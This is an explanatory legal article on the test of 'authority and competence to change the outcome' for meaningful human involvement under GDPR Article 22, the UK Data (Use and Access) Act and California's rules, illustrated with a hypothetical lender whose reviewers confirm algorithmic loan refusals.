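# Authority and competence to change the outcome as a legal test of meaningful human involvement

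## Article 22 and the origin of the test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that an organisation leaves entirely to a machine and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, stopping a housing benefit or rejecting a job application. The restriction does not cover decisions in which a human takes a real part. The GDPR does not define what counts as a real part, but Europe's data protection authorities, which enforce the law, have supplied their own test. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must check the machine's output.

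The word "solely", on which Article 22 depends, is part of the GDPR itself, but the test of authority and competence comes from regulators' guidance. The GDPR is legislation and binds companies, public bodies and courts. When people dispute its meaning, the Court of Justice of the EU gives the authoritative reading. Guidance tells organisations how the enforcers understand the law, but a court is free to disagree with it.

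### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Under paragraph 1, every person has "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability or their performance at work. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

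The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly in the judgment usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. Recital 71, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention.

The fullest list of examples of which effects are significant enough to fall under Article 22 is in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) of the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which national data protection authorities worked together until 2018. Cancelling a contract, denying child benefit and refusing entry to a country all have legal effects. Decisions on credit, health care, employment and university admission can have similarly significant effects. Most targeted advertising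 does not have such effects, though the Working Party thought that repeated adverts for high-interest loans could if they were aimed at people in financial trouble.

The word "right" in paragraph 1 could be read as something a person has to claim. The Working Party rejected that reading and treated the paragraph as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The Court of Justice of the EU agreed in 2023, calling it a "prohibition in principle". A lender that refuses a loan in a way the paragraph forbids therefore breaks the law even if the applicant never complains.

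Paragraph 2 has three exceptions. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, may take a solely automated decision in these cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
- The person has given explicit consent.

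The Article 29 Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so that automation is not necessary if the controller has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. As an example of when automation might be necessary, it described an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically find the suitable candidates unless software first sifts out the irrelevant applications.

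If the controller relies on the exception for contracts or consent, paragraph 3 requires safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, that law must provide the safeguards, and according to the Court they must include the same rights. Paragraph 4 further limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, in solely automated decisions. It allows this only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again requires suitable safeguards.

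### Why it pays to say that a human decided

Article 22 does not apply if the controller can show human involvement in the decision. The controller then needs no exception, and the refused applicant has no right under Article 22 to human review or to contest the result. The limit in paragraph 4 does not apply either, although the GDPR's general rules on sensitive data still do.

Some disclosure duties also depend on whether a decision is solely automated. A controller that takes solely automated decisions must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. For other decisions based on profiling, the Article 29 Working Party only recommended giving this information, as good practice.

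When Article 22 does not apply, the controller must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. It needs a lawful basis for using the data, and the data must be accurate. It will usually also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people that is required before high-risk processing. The provision on these assessments covers extensive evaluations of people on which significant decisions are "based", without the word "solely", and the Working Party took this to include decisions in which a human has a part. But the rules that most burden a business handling large numbers of cases, such as having to justify automation and having to reopen individual cases on demand, apply only to solely automated decisions.

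Staff costs also give organisations a reason to keep human involvement nominal. The Working Party conceded that routine human involvement can be impractical or impossible when the quantity of data is very large. An organisation in that position can defend full automation under one of the exceptions, or it can pay enough people to examine the cases properly. A much cheaper option is to have one person at the end of the process approve whatever the system produces, so that on paper a human has decided every case.

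### From the French law of 1978 to the Working Party's test

Both the rule in Article 22 and the gap in it predate the GDPR. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public administrations and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. A French bank could therefore use a computer's profile of a customer as long as it also based the decision on something else.

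The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The directive had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. It needed national laws to give it effect, whereas the GDPR applies directly. The GDPR kept the word "solely" but added an exception for consent and a right to human intervention. As the Article 29 Working Party pointed out, it also added "similarly" before "significantly affects", which ties the threshold to the seriousness of a legal effect.

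None of these texts set out what the human had to do. If "solely" were read literally, the rule would not cover a decision once a person had glanced at a screen. The Working Party addressed this in its guidelines, WP251rev.01, which it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The guidelines define a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement in the decision process, but they add: "The controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement." If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated.

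Under the test, human oversight counts only if the controller makes sure that it is meaningful and more than "a token gesture". Someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" should carry out the oversight and consider all the relevant data as part of the analysis.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Working Party gave an example that passes the test, in which an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation and a human reviews it, taking account of other factors in making the final decision. The other factors matter because a reviewer who checks only whether the score is below the cut-off adds nothing to what the software has already done.

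The passage mixes two kinds of requirement. Authority and competence are properties of the reviewer, and a controller could document them with a job description and a training certificate. Actual influence and consideration of all the relevant data concern what happens in each case, which a job description cannot prove. The Working Party did not explain how the two kinds relate to each other, for instance whether a fully authorised and well-trained reviewer who never departs from the machine's output has any actual influence on the result. It also did not say how many cases one person can review or how an employer may treat reviewers who often disagree with the software.

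Its one piece of practical advice was that the controller should identify and record, in the impact assessment, the degree of any human involvement and the stage at which it takes place. A regulator can then ask for this record and compare it with what staff do. However, degree and stage are fairly coarse entries, and a controller could fill in both truthfully without mentioning workload.

### How much weight the guidelines carry

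The cover page of the guidelines describes the Working Party as an "independent European advisory body". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party when the GDPR began to apply, on 25 May 2018, and endorsed WP251rev.01 the same day. Because the Board brings together the heads of the national authorities, the endorsement made the test the common position of the authorities that enforce Article 22. Board guidelines are meant to encourage consistent application of the GDPR, but they are not law, and neither controllers nor courts have to follow them.

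In an explanatory note of April 2026, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Council officials discussed having the Board issue a formal opinion on a different subject, the masking of identities in data. They preferred an opinion to guidelines because it would be better anchored in the GDPR's procedures, but wrote that it too would have "no direct binding effect" on controllers or national authorities. At most, it could lead to a binding decision by the Board in a particular case later.

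An organisation that ignores the guidelines risks a fine, because the authorities that endorsed them also investigate complaints and can fine breaches of Article 22 up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A controller facing such a fine can argue in court that the regulators demand more than the word "solely" requires, and an applicant who was refused can argue that they demand too little. In 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, as the Working Party had five years earlier. The judgment did not confirm the test of authority and competence, because the case concerned an automated credit score and the Court did not discuss what a human reviewer must be able to do.

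### Human involvement and human intervention

People confuse human involvement with human intervention under Article 22, partly because the names are alike. Human involvement is a person's part in taking the decision before the organisation applies it. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Human intervention is a review that the person affected can demand after a solely automated decision permitted by one of the exceptions. Article 22 still applies to that decision, and the right to this review is one of the conditions for taking it lawfully.

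One lender might have an employee study each application before a refusal goes out, while another lets software send the refusals and has a small team re-examine cases on request. Article 22 does not apply to the first lender if the employee's study is genuine, but it does apply to the second, which therefore needs an exception. The second lender cannot use its appeals team to defend the automatic refusals, because the Article 29 Working Party looks for a "prior and meaningful assessment by a human" and many refused applicants will never ask for a review.

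The Working Party described the reviewer in nearly the same terms for human involvement and human intervention. Intervention must come from someone with the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", who should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. The Working Party gave no reason for replacing "competence" with "capability", and the most likely explanation is loose drafting. The passage on intervention also uses "must" where the one on involvement uses "should". This too is weak evidence of a different standard, because the sentence just before the "should" requires the controller to ensure meaningful oversight, and it is hard to see how a reviewer without authority or competence could provide it.

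Official texts sometimes use "intervention" to mean involvement. In an example about mortgages, the Working Party wrote of "meaningful intervention" by humans before the bank applies any decision, which is involvement in the sense used here. Recital 71 does the same when it refers to recruitment without human intervention. Readers can usually tell which is meant from when the human acts.

### The Digital Omnibus has not changed Article 22

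In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The EU had not adopted the change by late October 2026, so the original 2016 text was still in force, including the right in paragraph 1, the three exceptions and the safeguards. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions could go ahead once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

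The institutions split off the part of the package on artificial intelligence and handled it faster than the GDPR part. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a final approval in June, which covered only the artificial intelligence part. For the GDPR part, the Council's presidency, which chairs the member states' talks, had produced five compromise drafts by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

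The Commission wanted two changes. The first would have replaced the right in paragraph 1 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that controllers may take such decisions on certain conditions. The second was to make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Several member states objected to the first change, and the Council of the EU explained in its April note that the presidency's draft kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. In its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), the campaign network EDRi had already welcomed an earlier draft for preserving key safeguards of the GDPR, but warned that other modifications could still affect how those safeguards work in practice.

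The point about contracts remains in the 21 May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under one of its recitals, the possibility of a human decision does not prevent the controller from automating the decision, and a controller that can choose between equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one.

Both the Commission's version and the May draft keep the word "solely" and add nothing about reviewers, so the test of authority and competence would remain under either. The clarification on contracts could change how much the test matters, however. A lender that can more easily rely on the contract exception has less reason to claim that a human made the decision. The quality of the human intervention that refused applicants can demand afterwards would then matter more. Another recital in the May draft would give the guidelines slightly more weight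 through a request that national authorities make sure their own guidance does not contradict the Board's.

### A reviewer with a working override button

A hypothetical lender illustrates the dispute. It uses an algorithm to assess loan applications, and an employee must review and sign off each refusal the algorithm proposes before it is sent. The reviewer signs off 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The reviewer can override the algorithm and change the outcome with one click. The lender ranks reviewers on speed and on how many of their overrides later prove mistaken, but confirming a refusal that should have been a loan does not affect their ranking.

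A loan refusal meets two of the three conditions in Article 22, because it is a decision and refusal of credit is the standard example of a significant effect. So Article 22 applies only if the decision is also solely automated.

The lender can point to a named person who sees every case before the decision takes effect and who has formal authority, meaning permission on paper and in the software to change the outcome. Its impact assessment can truthfully record human involvement at the final stage of every refusal. A refused applicant would reply that the reviewer lacks practical authority, meaning a real possibility of using that permission given the time, the targets and the consequences. Someone who confirms 200 refusals a day, the applicant would argue, has no actual influence on the result. If the applicant is right, the lender is taking solely automated decisions every working day.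 It then needs an exception for them, and it must give every refused applicant the safeguards it thought it had avoided.

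## Authority: the power to change a decision

The Article 29 Working Party's test requires a reviewer with authority to change the decision itself. The lender's reviewer who signs off 200 refusals a day can reverse any of them with one click, but many people who check automated decisions have less power. They may only be able to add a note to the file, pass the case to a manager, delay it for a day or correct a wrong figure. An employer may call any of these human oversight, but the test is stricter.

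A reviewer has authority if their own conclusion decides what happens to the person, even when it differs from the system's output. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, looks for a power or task that lets the reviewer change the outcome. It calls this "competence", meaning legal power, as in a court's competence to hear a case. It covers knowledge and skill separately, under training.

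Its example is a prisoner in Spain who applies for parole or for a move to the more open "third-degree" regime. A judge decides on the basis of a report that includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending. A prison officer ensures that the decision takes effect but can change neither the decision nor the prediction. Even if the officer knows the prisoner better than anyone else in the process and is sure that the prediction is wrong, the officer's role does not count as human involvement in the decision, though the judge's role might.

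### Powers that fall short of authority

If a person can only comment on a decision, someone else or the software still determines the outcome. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separated influence from authority in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* One of its criteria is the ability to influence the outcome, and another is "discretion and authority to alter the decision". A caseworker's note about a refusal may influence a colleague who reads it and has the power to act on it. The caseworker does not have even that influence if the refusal goes out whether or not anyone reads the note.

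Escalation moves a case to somebody who may have authority. If that senior person studies the case and decides it, the human involvement is theirs rather than that of the employee who escalated it. The power to delay a decision is useful only together with another power, such as the power to reverse it. An employee who can delay the termination of a benefit for two days gives a colleague time to reverse it, but if no colleague does, the benefit ends on the third day.

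The power to correct input data is the easiest to mistake for authority, because it can change the result. Suppose the lender's software has read an applicant's monthly income as an annual figure. An employee fixes the mistake, the software recalculates, and the applicant gets the loan, but the software has still made the decision. If the data are right but the refusal is unreasonable, perhaps because the applicant missed two payments while in hospital, the employee can't change it. The ICO's draft supports this reading. Under the draft, the rules on automated decisions still apply where a person only enters the data and the system does the rest, and correcting a figure is much the same as entering it.

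### Formal and practical authority

A reviewer can have the formal power to change a decision and still be unable to use it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft published for consultation in March 2025, gives an example from the workplace. An organisation uses an algorithm to monitor its employees' performance. The system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to make changes in the system.

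This manager is competent to judge the output and knows that it is wrong. The manager may well have formal authority too, since managers usually decide what to do about poor performance. But the manager lacks practical authority, which a page of instructions would supply.

How much this matters depends on what happens after the alert, which the Dutch example doesn't specify. If the alert is only a message to the manager, the manager can ignore it. If it feeds into a rating that later determines pay or dismissal, ignoring the email leaves the error on the wrong person's record. The manager has more control in an example from the ICO's draft, where a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, but the employee gets a warning only if an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue one. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement.

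The Dutch Data Protection Authority wrote that reviewers must be allowed to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. It added that even reviewers with formal authorisation may face practical obstacles that can make their involvement less meaningful. Some obstacles are technical, such as a screen with no override option, which would prevent reviewers from using a power their job description grants. The AEPD expects software for digital procedures to let the person intervene in any circumstance. Other obstacles are social, such as a strict hierarchy or the fear of punishment for overriding.

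"Less meaningful" is a matter of degree, but Article 22 either applies to a decision or does not. The Dutch draft does not specify when the obstacles become serious enough for the decision to count as solely automated. If an override takes 30 seconds longer than a confirmation, the delay is probably harmless on its own. But if an override takes 20 minutes and a written justification while a confirmation takes one click, a busy reviewer will rarely override, and a regulator would have good grounds for treating the power as nominal.

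The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), says the guidance calls for "genuine authority to override decisions", along with suitable timing and manageable workloads. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in a paper on human oversight (EDPS, 2025) that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. It gave lack of control over the system as one frequent reason. All of these texts are non-binding guidance.

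### The review must come before the decision takes effect

Reviewers with full power to override a decision must also be able to use it in time. Under the ICO's draft, human involvement must come before the controller applies the decision to the person, while the outcome can still change. The AEPD likewise expects the procedure to let the reviewer step in before then.

The ICO gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. If software freezes an account on Friday evening because it suspects fraud, and an employee lifts the freeze on Monday, the customer has spent the weekend without access to the account. The employee had authority on Monday and may have used it well, but the freeze was still solely automated because no human took part in the decision to impose it.

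Involvement can also come too early to count. The ICO reasons that designing or building a system happens long before any decision about a particular person and cannot alter a specific outcome. It makes an allowance for simple rules set by a human. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the software that rejects other cards is only applying that decision. The allowance does not cover systems that evaluate people, such as a lettings platform that judges prospective tenants by their letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour. A fixed minimum income for a loan would fall somewhere between these two examples, and the draft does not settle whether the allowance covers it.

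The reviewer has to act after the system produces an output about a particular person and before that output takes effect, and sometimes there is almost no time between the two. The AEPD gives catching a flight, attending an event and entering a gym as examples where the effects may come too quickly for a reviewer to use their power. An airline could give a gate supervisor full authority over its boarding software's decisions, but that authority would not help a passenger whom the software turns away as the doors close.

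The Dutch authority considered human involvement less meaningful if the person only checks a finished output, especially when it is unclear how the algorithm reached it, because by then the decision has essentially been made. It accepted that a thorough human analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. The lender's reviewer sees nothing until the software has proposed a refusal, so their analysis would have to be thorough to count as meaningful involvement.

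### Why spot checks are not enough

In its draft, the ICO expects the person involved to apply its criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Ad hoc spot checks are therefore not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants in a month and an employee properly examines 50 of the refusals before they go out, those 50 may fall outside the rules on automated decisions, but the other 950 are solely automated.

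The same reasoning would apply if the lender chose the 50 cases by risk instead of at random. It also doesn't help the lender to show that the software was right in 49 of the 50. That is some evidence that the software is accurate, but an accurate decision can still be solely automated. The ICO's draft concerns UK law, but Article 22 in the EU leads to the same conclusion because it gives each person a right concerning "a decision", not the controller's procedures in general.

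The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the same draft guidance, says that spot checks cannot serve as human intervention after the decision either, because the person affected has to request that intervention. A refused applicant, for example, cannot ask to be in the lender's sample.

### UK law: a statutory definition and five draft criteria

The EU's test exists only in guidance, but the UK has put part of it into legislation. The UK GDPR is the version of the regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

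The word "meaningful" is binding law in the UK, while in the EU it comes from guidance by the Article 29 Working Party. Article 22A does not mention authority or competence. But its phrase "in the taking of the decision" gives the timing condition a basis in the statute, because someone who looks at a case after the decision has taken effect had no part in taking it.

The ICO's draft guidance fills in the rest. For human involvement to be meaningful, it expects a human to:

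- assess and review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO says the list is not exhaustive, so a reviewer could meet all five criteria and still fall short. The controller must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is often so complex that reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge the result.

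The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) explained in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The draft says that human involvement "must" be active, not a token gesture, and "must" come before the controller applies the decision. It uses "should" for the five criteria. The ICO has therefore stated the timing condition as law, but presents authority as the way it expects controllers to meet a legal standard. A controller could in theory argue that someone without authority took a meaningful part in a decision, although it is hard to think of a convincing example.

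A finding that human reviewers lack authority has less serious consequences for a controller in the UK than in the EU. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions if the controller provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender whose reviewers lack authority would not usually need one of the three exceptions in the EU's Article 22. It would have to give refused applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes ICO research which found that many employers with automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions. Several did not know or acknowledge this, so their applicants were probably not getting those safeguards.

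The criteria could still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter wrote in August that the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer. The ICO passed its functions to a new body on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". At that point, the March draft was still the fullest statement of the regulator's position.

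Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to have regard to it in enforcement. Neither duty applies to ordinary guidance. If the code includes the authority criterion, a refused applicant could rely on that criterion in court much more easily. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, and the law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, advised organisations to watch for them.

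### California's three-part definition

California has made the authority to change a decision part of its binding rules. Its privacy regulator finalised regulations on automated decision-making technology on 24 July 2025, and the state office that checks new regulations approved them on 23 September. According to Rijo, businesses must comply with the duties on this technology from 1 January 2027.

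The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer to meet three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

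Both California's definition and the ICO's draft criteria include authority and understanding, as the Article 29 Working Party did in 2017. California ties the two together more closely, because authority there means being able to act on one's own analysis. A reviewer who may override a score only for typing errors would therefore lack authority if their analysis showed that the score was unfair for some other reason. The ICO's word "discretion" probably excludes this arrangement too, but less clearly.

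California's rule also refers to any other relevant information, while the ICO's fifth criterion covers the data and factors on which the decision was based. On a literal reading, a reviewer could satisfy the ICO's criterion by looking only at what the software has already used. In the Working Party's example of a decision that passes the test, a human takes other factors into account, which is closer to California's rule.

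Neither list includes a minimum time per case, the number of reviewers or protection for a reviewer who disagrees with the software. The ICO gives advice on caseload elsewhere, and because its list is non-exhaustive, it could still treat an impossible workload as a reason to find the involvement meaningless. California's list is closed, so a complaint about workload there would have to fit under one of the three parts, most likely the duty to review and analyse. The lender's reviewer has authority to change the decision and may understand the score, but it is doubtful how much analysis they do in less than two and a half minutes per refusal.

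### Three reviewers with limited powers

Most organisations limit what a reviewer can do. Three kinds of limit are common, and neither the GDPR nor the UK statute expressly settles whether a reviewer under any of them keeps enough authority for human involvement to count as meaningful.

**Override only with a manager's consent.** This reviewer can confirm a refusal alone but needs a manager's agreement to reverse one, and so lacks authority as defined above. The manager has that authority and can supply the human involvement in the cases that reach them by studying the file and deciding. But when the reviewer agrees with the software, the case doesn't reach the manager, so nobody with the power to change the decision has looked at it.

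Requiring a second signature only when the reviewer disagrees with the software makes agreement the easier choice. The lender could argue that the reviewer and the manager count as a team, and that every doubtful refusal reaches someone who can reverse it. Regulators do accept shared review. The Dutch authority recommends teams where one person cannot master both the subject and the algorithm, and the AEPD thinks supervision by more than one person is sometimes necessary. But a lender that wanted a second opinion for accuracy would presumably want one on some confirmations too.

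The best test of the lender's reply is what the managers do. The team has practical authority if the managers read the files and usually consent when the reviewer has a good reason. It lacks that authority if they turn down nearly every request, or take three days to answer when refusals go out automatically after one day.

The AEPD mentions a limit on the number of decisions a person can dispute as an example of pressure on the reviewer's independence. Such a cap also removes the reviewer's authority once it is reached. Suppose the lender's reviewer sees 4,000 proposed refusals in a month of 20 working days and may reverse 40 of them. If 3 per cent of the refusals are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the reviewer will come across six a day and reach the cap on the seventh day. Nobody has the power to change the 2,600 refusals in the remaining 13 days, so they are solely automated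 even if the reviewer reads every page. Over the month, at least 80 of the 120 wrong refusals stand.

A reviewer who saves overrides for the worst errors can make them last the month, but then has to let through other refusals they believe are wrong. Whether an applicant gets the loan would depend partly on how many other mistakes the software has made that month. A cap so high that no reviewer comes near it would do little harm. The Dutch draft gives an example of a limit without a number, in which a firm that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. This could be worse than a numerical cap, because the reviewers do not know how often is too often and may stay well below the limit the firm has in mind.

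A reviewer may have the power to approve but not to refuse. If this means that the reviewer can only approve the software's output, the reviewer has no authority. If it means that the reviewer can grant a loan that the software has refused but cannot refuse one that it has granted, the reviewer has full authority over the refusals, which are the decisions applicants are most likely to complain about, and none over the approvals.

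The approvals are therefore solely automated, and the rules on automated decisions apply to them if they have a legal or similarly significant effect. The ICO gives "approving or refusing" access to a public service, benefit or licence as an example of a legal effect, so a favourable decision can have such an effect. A loan that the borrower cannot afford to repay can also change that person's circumstances. The lender would need to treat its approvals as automated and its refusals as human decisions, even though they come from the same software and department. If the reviewer could instead stop a loan but not grant one, every refusal would be solely automated.

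The Dutch authority warned that an algorithm can limit reviewers to a yes or no where they might earlier have found a tailored solution, and that this can reduce their autonomy. For example, a loan officer who might once have offered a smaller sum or a longer repayment period may now only be able to approve or refuse the full loan. The officer can still reverse a refusal, and so keeps authority in the narrow sense, but an applicant who could have repaid half the amount may get nothing.

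## Competence: the ability to see that a decision is wrong

"Competence" in the Article 29 Working Party's test can mean legal power, which is how the AEPD uses the word, or the ability to do a job well. If it meant power, it would repeat "authority", and the test would not require ability. The lender could then use temporary staff who know nothing about credit, as long as it gave them the power to override decisions and told them they were free to use it. They would still have to consider all the relevant data, but a person can read an entire credit file without recognising what is wrong with it. The AEPD avoids this result by making ability a separate criterion, but a controller that adopted its definition of competence and skipped the heading on training would not avoid it.

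"Competence" is better read as ability than as legal power. The Working Party's alternative word, "capability", hardly ever means a legal power. The Dutch Data Protection Authority takes competence to mean the knowledge and skills needed to make the decision, together with a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024), the AI Act requires competence, training and authority. "Competence" would be redundant in that list if it meant authority. A Dutch appeal court also looked at reviewers' qualifications in a 2023 judgment against Uber. The GDPR doesn't settle the matter because, as Levitina notes, it sets no quality requirements for the people who take part in decisions.

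### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs to know the subject. The AEPD gives the example of an automated diagnosis, which only a health professional in the relevant specialty can knowledgeably dispute. In lending, this might mean knowing that a roofer earns little in January and makes up for it in June. The Dutch authority suggests that controllers ask whether their reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm.

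An experienced loan officer may still know nothing about how the software behaves. The ICO's general guidance on AI says training should cover how the system works, when and why it may mislead, and how often it could be wrong. The guidance describes two common sources of error in systems that learn from data. One is outliers, applicants whose circumstances differ from those of the people in the training data. The other is design choices, such as sorting ages into bands, which can make the model treat a 39-year-old and a 40-year-old quite differently.

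Experts in a subject do not automatically know where an AI system is weak. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They proposed only later to focus on the tests where they expected the AI to do worst, such as those with unique answers or with zero or full marks. Redoing all the work loses the time that the system was meant to save. A reviewer who knows the system's weak points can spend longer on the riskier files, but would still have to assess the others under the ICO's draft criteria.

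The reviewer must also be able to see the relevant data. The Dutch authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary payment into a huge one. An algorithm may flag the payment as fraud, while a person would quickly recognise a typing error, but the person has to see the payment to do so. A screen that shows only a risk score of 0.5 gives the reviewer nothing to check, and a screen with a thousand data points isn't much better. The AEPD includes how the controller collected the data in its list of necessary information, and it expects reviewers to have software that can display the material in a usable form.

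Finally, a reviewer can see some mistakes only by knowing facts the system never had. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer who knows the employee was at the dentist that morning can see that the output is misleading, even though every figure in it is correct.

### Reviewing with the same data as the system

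According to the ICO's AI guidance, reviewers who can use only the system's own data are arguably not taking additional factors into account, so their review may not be meaningful and the decision may count as solely automated. This argument builds on the Working Party's example of a decision that is not solely automated, in which a human considers other factors before deciding. The guidance still refers to Article 22, which the UK replaced in February 2026.

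This argument works in the lender example if the reviewer sees only the score and the income, debts and payment history from which the software calculated it. For the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital, the record shows the missed payments but not the hospital stay. Even an excellent reviewer therefore has little reason to question the refusal and can only repeat the software's reasoning.

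The argument is less convincing for other errors. If the software has read a monthly salary as an annual one, the reviewer can spot the mistake from the same data, because €2,400 a year is too low for a full-time nurse. The reviewer may also decide that two missed payments in six years deserve less weight than the software gives them. Overriding the software for either reason would be a real influence on the result.

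The Dutch authority's version works better in these cases. Under it, reviewers can judge whether the algorithm's data are enough, and the review is less meaningful if they have no room to make that judgment. The lender would not need to supply outside facts for every refusal, but it would have to let the reviewer phone an applicant when something in the file looks odd. The applicant who was in hospital would benefit only if the reviewer thought to ask about the missed payments, which depends partly on training.

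The ICO notes that asking for more information can further reduce privacy and may bring back human bias. Details of a hospital stay are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than salary data. The Dutch authority also warns that people may see a request for extra information as negative.

### When nobody can interpret the output

A well-trained reviewer with the whole file may still be unable to judge an output if the model is too complicated to follow. The ICO suggests checking whether the reviewer can predict how the output would change with different inputs, identify which inputs contributed most to it, and recognise when the output might be wrong.

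Suppose the lender's model combines 300 variables, the effect of each depending on the others, and the screen shows a single number. The reviewer has learnt in training that 3 per cent of refusals are wrong, which is six of the 200 made each day. Knowing the error rate doesn't help the reviewer find those six, because the screen shows only a number below the cut-off for every refusal. More training on the model's average performance wouldn't help either, because the reviewer needs a reason to doubt a particular output and the system doesn't provide one.

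The reviewer could assess each application from scratch and compare the result with the model's. This can work if people are good at the decision without help, but it takes much longer. And when the two results differ, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model has made a mistake or found a real pattern that people miss.

Another option is an explanation tool such as LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case to estimate which inputs mattered most. The ICO accepts that such explanations can sometimes reveal errors, but warns that they do not represent the logic of the underlying model and can mislead. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people received an explanation of an algorithm and used the algorithm over several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

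According to the ICO, if meaningful review is impossible, reviewers may start agreeing with the system without judgment, and the decisions are then effectively solely automated. It therefore wants controllers to consider interpretability from the design phase. A reviewer's competence depends partly on which model the lender chose, perhaps years before it hired the reviewer. Training cannot make up for an opaque model, and according to Levitina even the controller may be unable to find out how its system reaches decisions.

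### Do able reviewers with authority correct errors?

Regulators worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Dutch authority cites research on police in London, who overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition. The opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, can also undermine a review. The authority describes it as people distrusting an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

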